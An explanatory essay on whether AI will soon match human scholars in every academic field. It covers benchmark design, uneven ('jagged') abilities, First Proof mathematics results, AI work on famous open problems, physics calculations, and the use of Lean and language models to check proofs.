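# Will AI soon match or exceed human scholars in every academic field?

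## What the claim says and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence systems now do part of the work of university scholars, including solving research problems, checking arguments, summarising literatures and writing code for data analysis. Some of the people who build them expect them to do most of the rest within a few years, at least as well as human experts. Whether AI will soon match scholars in every academic field depends on what the claim means as well as on the evidence. Two people looking at the same results can disagree about how close AI is if one judges it by exam scores and the other by whole careers.

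### The systems and the tests

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. Longer work needs a harness, which is the software around the model that splits up the work, calls the model repeatedly and checks its output. When the model writes a request to search a database or run a program, the harness carries out the request and calls the model again with the result. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps like this, with tools such as search, code or laboratory software.

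A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GPQA, for example, is a set of doctoral-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search. The scorer may be a program with an answer key, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that an agent's benchmark score measures the model and the harness together. Comparing a system with scholars also requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, a system that scores 60% might be far ahead of the specialists or far behind them.

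### What the companies aim for

Several leading AI companies say they aim to build AI that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive domains, according to *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google (2025) described it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

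Anthropic speaks of "powerful AI" instead, and its wording bears more directly on scholarship. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected systems with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a definition from an earlier essay: a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate "across most relevant fields" and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. By August 2026 the wording on Anthropic's policy page was "many fields".

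Statements about "most" or "many" are weaker than a claim about every academic field. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still do poor work on Hittite grammar, since hardly anyone pays for that work. Amodei comes closest to the full claim. He writes that if the present exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, but he adds that the trend may not continue.

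A company can aim to build such a system without planning to hand everything over to it. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI than its charter had, as Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported. Two months later, the company's leaders listed an automated AI researcher among their three main goals but rejected a future in which AI automates everything (Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*, 2026).

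### Which humans, which work, on what terms

Proposed measures of AI compare it with people of different levels of education and skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar at a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind's earlier five-level scale starts lower, with unskilled people, according to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These baselines are no use for judging scholarship, though they may suit a measure of general intelligence. Most adults cannot read a paper in algebraic topology, so a system that beats the median adult in that field may still be hopeless by a topologist's standards.

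"Human scholars" could realistically mean the typical researcher in a field, the specialist on the problem at hand, or the best person in the world. Their levels of skill differ widely. A competent historian of medieval France is a typical researcher in history but nearly a beginner on Ming tax registers. So a system might outdo the average member of a history department on those registers and still be well below the few dozen people who work on them.

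The claim also depends on what kind of work AI would have to match. An exam question has a known answer, and someone has already decided it is worth asking. A research task, such as proving a lemma or designing an experiment, may take weeks and may turn out to have no solution. A career includes all of this, as well as choosing problems, training students, and slowly discovering that a line of work was a mistake. Success at exams is weak evidence about careers, partly because exams consist of verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program or an answer key can check easily and reliably. AISI found AI systems strongest on such tasks and weaker where consequences take a long time to appear or where quality is a matter of judgement. Its interviews describe models from about 2025, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the distinction still holds.

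Some scholarship also requires physical work. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, points out that definitions of AGI have narrowed from everything a human can do to cognitive tasks alone (Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*). The usual test for a cognitive task is whether someone could do it remotely, but Toner doubts that this test separates cognitive from physical work cleanly. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop and makes new ones when they don't quite work. An older colleague could advise him over a video call, so the advice would count as cognitive, even though it draws on decades of hands-on experience. Amodei's definition gives the model no body but lets it control laboratory equipment through a computer. That covers work in a robotic materials laboratory much better than work in the machine shop.

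A forecast about the pace of science is different from a claim that AI will match scholars. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research into 5 to 10. A system could equal every biologist and still not produce that speedup, because recruiting patients for clinical trials and waiting for results takes time. It might also greatly speed up biology without equalling biologists at everything they do.

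The terms of the comparison can determine its result. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and tools. They also recommend testing the whole system, tools included, since nobody outside a company can easily separate a modern model from its parts. They admit that, oddly, a model then gains "intelligence" when someone writes it a better harness, as if a person became smarter by being handed a calculator. A sensible comparison with scholars would probably give both sides a library, software and a realistic amount of time. It would still be unclear what counts as one competitor. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and competing against a thousand copies for a week would be very different from competing against a single copy.

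The number of attempts matters too. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. The chance that three independent attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The fair figure depends on whether anyone can tell which attempts succeeded. A mathematician whose software checks every step of a proof needs only one success in three, so the 98% figure applies. The 42% figure is closer to the right measure for a historian who has three plausible accounts of the same riot and no quick way to tell which is sound.

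"Soon" usually means within a few years in these statements, and Anthropic's 2025 submission named late 2026 or early 2027. A forecast with a date also needs to specify the event it predicts, because a company can first demonstrate an ability internally well before ordinary departments rely on it.

### Three readings of "every field"

Suppose someone has made all these choices. One more remains, and it concerns how to add up the results. Take a list of disciplines and a list of kinds of scholarly work. Each combination is a field-task pair, such as checking proofs in topology. For each pair, divide the AI system's performance by the human baseline and call the result *r*. Parity is *r* = 1, and at *r* = 0.7 the system performs 70% as well as the people do. (Getting human and AI scores onto one scale is a problem of its own.) "AI matches human scholars" can then mean any of three things:

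- The average reading: the mean of *r* over all pairs is at least 1.
- The field-by-field reading: within each field, the mean of *r* over the kinds of work is at least 1.
- The every-pair reading: *r* is at least 1 for every single pair.

A system that satisfies the every-pair reading also satisfies the other two, and one that satisfies the field-by-field reading also satisfies the average reading. But a system can satisfy a weaker reading without satisfying a stronger one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

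| Invented values of *r* | Answering set questions | Checking others' work | Choosing questions | Field mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Biology | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| History | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The nine values add up to 9.0, so their mean is 1.0 and the claim is true on the average reading. Judged field by field, mathematics and biology pass and history fails. A company that had promised parity in "most disciplines" could fairly say it had delivered, because two of the three fields pass. But only four of the nine pairs of field and task reach 1: set questions in all three fields, and checking in mathematics. A department that let this system choose its research questions would get worse questions in every field.

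The average reading also depends on how much weight each kind of work receives. If choosing questions counts double, the overall mean drops from 1.0 to about 0.93 and the reading is no longer satisfied, although the system is the same. One very high value can also distort the average. With *r* = 5 in one pair, the other eight could average 0.5 and the overall mean would still be 1. The every-pair reading has neither weakness, but it gets harder to satisfy as the list gets longer. For example, splitting "checking others' work" into checking statistics, sources and reasoning gives the system three ways to fail instead of one.

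No human would pass the every-pair reading. If the baseline for each pair is a specialist in that pair, the system has to match the expertise of an entire university. Even a Nobel laureate in chemistry would fail in nearly every other field. The standard is severe but not unfair, because the claim covers every academic field and a university has a specialist in each.

### Why unevenness matters

An uneven pattern of abilities is commonly called "jagged". Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the term in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with knowledge workers first posted in September 2023. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI could easily do some tasks but not others that seemed about equally difficult to people. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", citing models that solved complex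 mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. In *Phrase*, a note on the word's history, O'Toole (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied within minutes to point out the earlier use, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it.

A system has a jagged profile if it is expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a system smooth if it is better than people at everything by the same margin, or worse than people at everything by the same margin. Because each person's skills are also uneven, the researchers compare systems with groups rather than individuals.

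*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of statistical data analyses. The AI reviewers read and ran the source code, which human referees typically do not, and most of what they found was missing from the human reviews. But they independently found fewer than 40% of the weaknesses that people had confirmed. They could verify that one statistical curve was computed correctly but could not judge whether its flatness supported the paper's scientific conclusion, though a statistician would probably consider both tasks part of the same job.

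If a system were perfectly smooth, every *r* would be equal and the three readings would give the same answer. Unevenness makes them differ. It has little effect on the average reading, because strengths offset weaknesses, but the every-pair reading depends entirely on the lowest score. In the invented table, every score would have to rise by 0.3 before the weakest pairs reached parity, and the overall mean would then be 1.3.

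Real scores show the same thing on a small scale. Morris and colleagues give results for two Google models from 2025 on a mathematics contest for strong school students and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 in the contest, against a human average of 6.24, and 41% on the puzzles, against 64.2%. The ratios of model to human scores are about 2.1 and 0.64, so their mean is well above 1 but the model fails on the every-pair reading. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, or about 2.3 and 1.2, and passes on both readings. About three quarters of the improvement in these ratios came from the weaker skill. Two tests against non-scholars prove little about how AI compares with scholars, but they show that a gap can close within one generation of models.

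People who follow AI tend to adopt one reading without saying so. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this choice is closely related to how capable they think AI is overall. The researchers at Google DeepMind lean towards judging it by its worst. Morris and colleagues measure progress towards AGI by the lowest level of ability, the "floor", and all three example profiles in Burnell and colleagues depend on whether a system reaches a threshold in each of ten mental faculties.

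People disagree about how long the unevenness will last. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that it will soon stop mattering. Pueyo's argument is that human ability is roughly fixed and AI ability is growing fast, so AI will end up above the human level even at the things it is relatively bad at. In the terms used above, the lowest *r* passes 1 while the others go far beyond it. Mollick answers that general progress may not fix some weaknesses. His main example is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and he argues that one such weakness can block a whole job, since a system is only as functional as its worst component. But he also expects companies to concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, so a weakness can look permanent until shortly before it disappears. On either view, when AI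 matches scholars in every field depends on how fast its lowest scores rise, and its highest scores are a poor guide to that.

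## Solving well-posed research problems in mathematics and physics

AI systems have made the most progress on research problems that someone has already stated precisely. In mathematics, solving such a problem means proving a statement or finding a counterexample. In theoretical physics, it usually means deriving a formula or calculating a number. Unlike exam questions, these problems have no published answers, but a person has chosen each one and, in most tests, knows that it can be solved.

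### First Proof

The most careful test so far is First Proof, a benchmark that research mathematicians set up in early 2026. Contributors submit problems from their own work that they have solved but not published. Keeping the solutions private guards against contamination, where a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data or can be found with its search tools.

The first batch, in February, was an informal trial. The organisers posted ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week and released the solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own tests, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI seemed to do better with a model it was still training. Its chief scientist thought at least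 six of the solutions were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. OpenAI also admitted in *First Proof submissions* that its staff had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was not a controlled evaluation.

From the second batch on, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the June test. Each system received ten problems and had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions, at least two per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A gap was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to repair it without anyone checking the repair. *Nature* reported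 that no earlier test had combined research-level problems that the systems had not seen in training with formal grading by mathematicians.

Four systems took part: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three harnesses from academic teams. Between them they solved seven of the ten problems. The best was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro and also called models from Google and Anthropic.

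Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil's score as six or seven and attributed the uncertainty to borderline grades. The score was six, since the editors passed ProofCouncil on Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. It returned nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept sending errors until the harness ran out of time. The editors find it plausible that it would have passed, since GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave an essentially flawless proof and ProofCouncil did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. Seven is therefore a fair estimate of ProofCouncil's ability.

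In October, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built around GPT-6 Astra, had solved nine of ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Best system in a graded test | no formal grading | ProofCouncil, 6 | ProofCouncil, 9 |
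| OpenAI's model without a harness | no formal grading | GPT-5.5 Pro, 5 | GPT-6 Astra, 7 |
| Solved by at least one system | 2, in the organisers' tests | 7 | 10 |

The other October entries did much worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a 2026 paper on a different harness, reproduces the full scores. MerLean, a harness that ran on GPT-6 Astra and a related model, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra managed alone. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and submitted only five solutions, a prudent choice because the organisers had begun to subtract marks for wrong answers. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none. The median entry solved four problems, and only one system solved nine of the ten.

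Costs fell between June and October while scores rose. ProofCouncil's cost dropped from about $3,200 to $1,888, and OpenAI's from $117 with GPT-5.5 Pro to $36 with Astra. In October, Astra cost about $5 per solved problem and ProofCouncil about $210. Spending more doesn't reliably solve more problems. In June, a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799 and solved five problems, the same number that GPT-5.5 Pro solved for $117.

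Correct proofs often came with poor scholarship. Problem 2 in June was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already proved in print. Two systems followed his paper closely enough to reuse its labels but didn't cite it, which referees would treat as plagiarism in a human submission. On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem that matched the statement it had to prove. Referees also complained that solutions spent too long on routine steps and too little on the hard ones. Citation had improved by October, but referees found it adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. In June the editors had told referees to pass any comprehensible, correct proof however badly it was written or sourced, so the headline scores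 measure little besides correctness.

The contributors' notes on difficulty show that people and AI systems find different problems hard. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious effort into Problem 6, yet two systems gave essentially flawless proofs of it. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on Problem 4, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. None of the four systems solved Problem 8, which its contributors thought an advanced graduate student could solve. A similar result in the literature helped the systems most. Three of them solved Problem 2, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof into the new setting. On Problem 5, about random processes, however, ProofCouncil found a different argument from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result.

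### What ten problems can establish

Ten problems are a small sample. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the long-run success rate behind such a result. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval runs from about 40% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra's 7 of 10, and from about 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil's 9 of 10. These overlap too much to establish from October's scores that ProofCouncil is better than GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine might also be luck, since 6 of 10 gives an interval of 31% to 83%. The change over the whole year is harder to attribute to chance, because February's 2 of 10 gives an interval of 6% to 51%, entirely below the one for October's best system.

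These intervals treat the problems as random draws from one unchanging pool, but each batch was new, and the longer proofs allowed in October probably let in harder problems. Before June's test, contributors tried their problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten finally chosen. This screening lowers scores, while the page limit raises them because it guarantees that a short proof exists, which someone working on an open problem can't assume. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but considers its run too short for meaningful extrapolation.

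First Proof also lacks a human baseline. Its contributors score ten out of ten by design, since they submit only problems they have solved. Nobody has given other specialists the same problems and the same 24 hours, which would be the fair comparison. They would probably solve far fewer than nine, judging by the weeks or months that several problems took their contributors. If so, the best systems are already ahead of the typical researcher at proving lemma-sized statements on demand. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reported a stronger view from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who thinks that during 2026 AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

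### Famous open problems

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. It states that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. It is a formal proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

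A person contributed a lot to this result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes six weeks of joint work in which Alpöge steered the search and Claude proposed and developed arguments. By the end Claude had far surpassed him, and he does not yet understand the whole proof. People may also have proved the hypothesis on their own. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* appeared.

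The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says that any smooth space that can be stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere can also be turned into it smoothly, without creases or corners. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) traces the question back to 1956, when John Milnor found "exotic" seven-dimensional spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary sphere, but not smoothly. The four-dimensional sphere remained the last major open case. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model constructs exotic four-dimensional spheres, along with a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The main paper distinguishes the exotic spheres from the ordinary one using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof takes a different route, as IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* explains, and it covers only the existence of a counterexample,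 not the papers' further results. The topologist Ciprian Manolescu, whose work the proof partly builds on, said it contains new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

Two more results concern the limits of computation. The Unique Games Conjecture is about lists of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell lists in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from lists in which almost none can, so the problem almost certainly has no fast general method. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October. The 3SUM hypothesis is that checking whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* by simplifying and strengthening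 an argument that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The exponent falls only from 2 to 1.9992, which would save about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers, before counting any overheads, so the result's importance is almost entirely theoretical.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on the same day. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi (2026) reports that a single model produced them, mostly from one prompt per problem, with about three hours of computing for each solution. Alpöge's weeks of steering were therefore unusual, and a model can now solve many hard problems without such help. It is less clear whether the models invent much. The same release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that the proof used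 many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

### Success rates over whole lists

We can learn little from famous successes about how often AI succeeds, because companies announce what worked, and calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI presented solutions to ten major problems, found with about $2,000 worth of computing. Zvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success.

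Google DeepMind published results in early 2026 for Aletheia, an agent with separate components that propose, check and revise solutions. In December 2025 the researchers ran it on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that, of 200 answers the researchers could clearly evaluate, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were mathematically correct. But 50 of the 63 relied on a reinterpretation that made the question trivial. The other 13 answered the intended question, which is 6.5% of the 200 evaluated answers and under 2% of the 700 problems.

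Newer systems do better, though nobody has repeated the Aletheia run with them. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, and some of those solutions are partial. The list contained much more prominent problems than most of Erdős's, so comparing the percentages probably understates the improvement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on the failures. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether the remaining 91% are just harder or have something in common that the model handles badly.

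Ordinary conjectures are a better guide to daily research than famous ones. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three OpenAI models in sequence, with each later model receiving only those still unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a median cost of less than $2 per attempt. Fresh copies of the models then checked these 125 proposals, and 84% passed, covering just over half of the 200 conjectures.

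The true share is probably lower, because no human expert checked the answers and some counterexamples relied on careless wording, much as Aletheia had. One was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures most likely meant to exclude such cases. About 60% of the counterexamples that survived checking in the first two rounds were objects that a specialist would routinely try. The third round, with the strongest model, mostly produced counterexamples that took more thought.

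Low percentages on open problems do not put AI behind scholars. Nobody had solved any of these problems when the runs began, and no mathematician could solve 9% of a list of 4,000 in a few weeks. Aletheia's weakness was reliability. It was wrong about two thirds of the time, with full confidence, and a mathematician with that record would soon lose the trust of colleagues. Formal proofs remove much of that weakness, since a program can reject bad arguments, but they don't prevent trivial readings of a problem, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

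### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) is a close counterpart to First Proof in physics, although physics has no equivalent test in which referees read every step. It contains 50 unpublished, well-defined calculations from current research. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. The Wilson interval for 49 of 50 is about 90% to nearly 100%, much narrower than any interval based on ten problems.

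The score is higher than those in First Proof partly because a program marks only the final answer, so a correct answer gets full marks even if the derivation is lucky or incomplete. The physicists also kept problems that agents could already solve, since they wanted a realistic sample, whereas First Proof's organisers screened June's problems against existing models. The agents could also use all the tools they would have in practice.

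Several answers that the physicists had first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. On those calculations the model was more accurate than the people who set them, which is unusually direct evidence of how AI compares with experts. However, this kind of rechecking tends to raise the model's score, because a disagreement prompts someone to look again, while a wrong answer that happens to match a mistaken key would go unnoticed.

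A correct number doesn't guarantee a sound argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending published theoretical physics, also checks the assumptions behind formulas and whether derivations are complete. The remaining failures involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra. A physicist who only needs the value of an integral can ignore most of this, but it matters to one who wants to know whether a result still holds when the assumptions change.

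### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians accept that AI can solve hard problems but object to treating solutions as the goal. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Three days later, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners protested in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They grant that models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and human interaction. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) also reports their point that mathematicians set problems to develop students' skills.

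The medallists' practical worry is that if claims arrive faster than people can digest them, it becomes harder to check them, pick out new methods and connect them with earlier work, as Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) explains. A famous problem can then stop attracting new ideas without having produced any. The Riemann proof lends this worry some support. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" by it but found it slightly unsatisfying, and noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

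Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objection will not age well. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and they accept the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spanning thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. AI proofs may likewise need a community to interpret them. The parallel is imperfect because the people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part, while Alpöge cannot yet follow all of his own proof. Nguyen could still be right if mathematicians, perhaps with AI's help, condense such proofs into something they can teach.

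The two sides disagree more about what mathematicians are for than about what AI can do. If a mathematician's job is to prove theorems, the best systems match or exceed experts on many well-posed problems. There is much less evidence that they can produce ideas other people can use, which the other side sees as the job, with proof as an intermediate step. Abouzaid and colleagues, who run First Proof, consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing how well AI does this.

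In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) tried to measure part of the difference by comparing public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems, using statistical models that score a text's emphasis from its wording. The AI accounts put more emphasis on having settled the problem (by about 1.0 standard deviation of the human papers) and on links between fields (about 0.9). The human papers put more emphasis on explaining methods (1.2), raising further questions (1.1) and stating limits (0.7). Ding found no clear difference in how general the results were.

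These figures don't show that AI thinks less about methods. Ding measured how people and companies present results in public, and for some problems the AI text was a summary of the original. Also, the AI accounts mostly announce solutions or major advances, while many of the human papers date from when the problem was still open. People who have only part of an answer write more about limits and next steps. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) avoids that problem by having models prove propositions from Euclid, which people proved long ago. It compares the earlier results that each proof relied on with those cited in Thomas Heath's classic English edition. Although the theorems were the same, the AI proofs shared a recognisable style that differed from the human one.

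## Checking proofs and finding errors in papers

AI systems now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and those proofs need checking. Checking is also part of ordinary academic work, since referees review papers for journals and supervisors look for mistakes in their students' drafts. AI can take on this work in two ways. A language model can read a proof in ordinary prose and judge whether it is sound, or a person or a model can translate the proof into Lean and let a program check every step.

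### What Lean guarantees

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a program can check Lean proofs mechanically: every symbol and rule has exactly one meaning, and the proof consists of self-contained units with stated premises and conclusions. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, however long or unreadable the proof is.

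The guarantee covers only the statement in Lean, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that *a* − *b* is at least 0 for all natural numbers *a* and *b* is then true in Lean but false in ordinary mathematics. Someone has to compare the two statements. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on formal verification for research, describes ways to automate this. If a trusted formal version of the statement exists, a program can try to prove each version from the other, though failure may only mean it didn't search long enough. If there is no trusted version, two language models can compare the formal statement with the original text. This check depends on the models interpreting the statement correctly, but they don't have to interpret the proof, which is usually much longer.

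Lean also can't check whether a result is new. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) points out that someone may have published an equivalent theorem seven years earlier.

The main obstacle is translating proofs into formal language. Barkallah and colleagues write that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that translating a research result can take experts months or years even with AI's help. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge and Claude completed in Lean within weeks, suggests this is changing. Where translation isn't a problem, Lean can replace referees. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures, and nobody had to read its proofs to establish that. But Lean is little help with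 most scholarship outside mathematics, because it can't check whether a survey sample was biased.

### Models as readers of proofs

VerifierBench, a benchmark from July 2026, measures how well models judge proofs written in ordinary prose. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians with doctoral training read each proof to the end, separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix, and labelled the proof valid or invalid. Eleven models then judged the same proofs.

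GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Its high score on valid proofs is not impressive by itself, because a checker that accepted every proof would score 100%. When Kong and colleagues also required the model to give the right reason for rejecting a proof, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, which means that about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a mistaken or incomplete explanation of the error.

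These are weak results for models that prove theorems so well. GPT-5.5 was the best prover in a companion test, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second on the undergraduate problems. Kong and colleagues compared proving and checking on 31 doctoral-level problems. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), so proving ability was only weakly correlated with overall accuracy in checking (0.21).

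One reason is that a prover can choose a route it is able to complete, while a checker has to follow someone else's. Of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, 28% had unjustified leaps or other reasoning errors, compared with 66% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two ways a model comes to accept a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeats the flawed step in its own words and approves it. In other cases it invents a missing argument and fails to report that the proof lacked one. A strong prover is probably more prone to the second mistake, because it can fill more gaps. Naik and colleagues made use of this tendency by prompting the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

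Models can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Strictness depends heavily on the prompt. In tests on olympiad proofs by Naik and colleagues, a prompt that demanded step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% and made models more likely to reject correct proofs. A model's rates on VerifierBench therefore depend on its instructions as well as the model itself.

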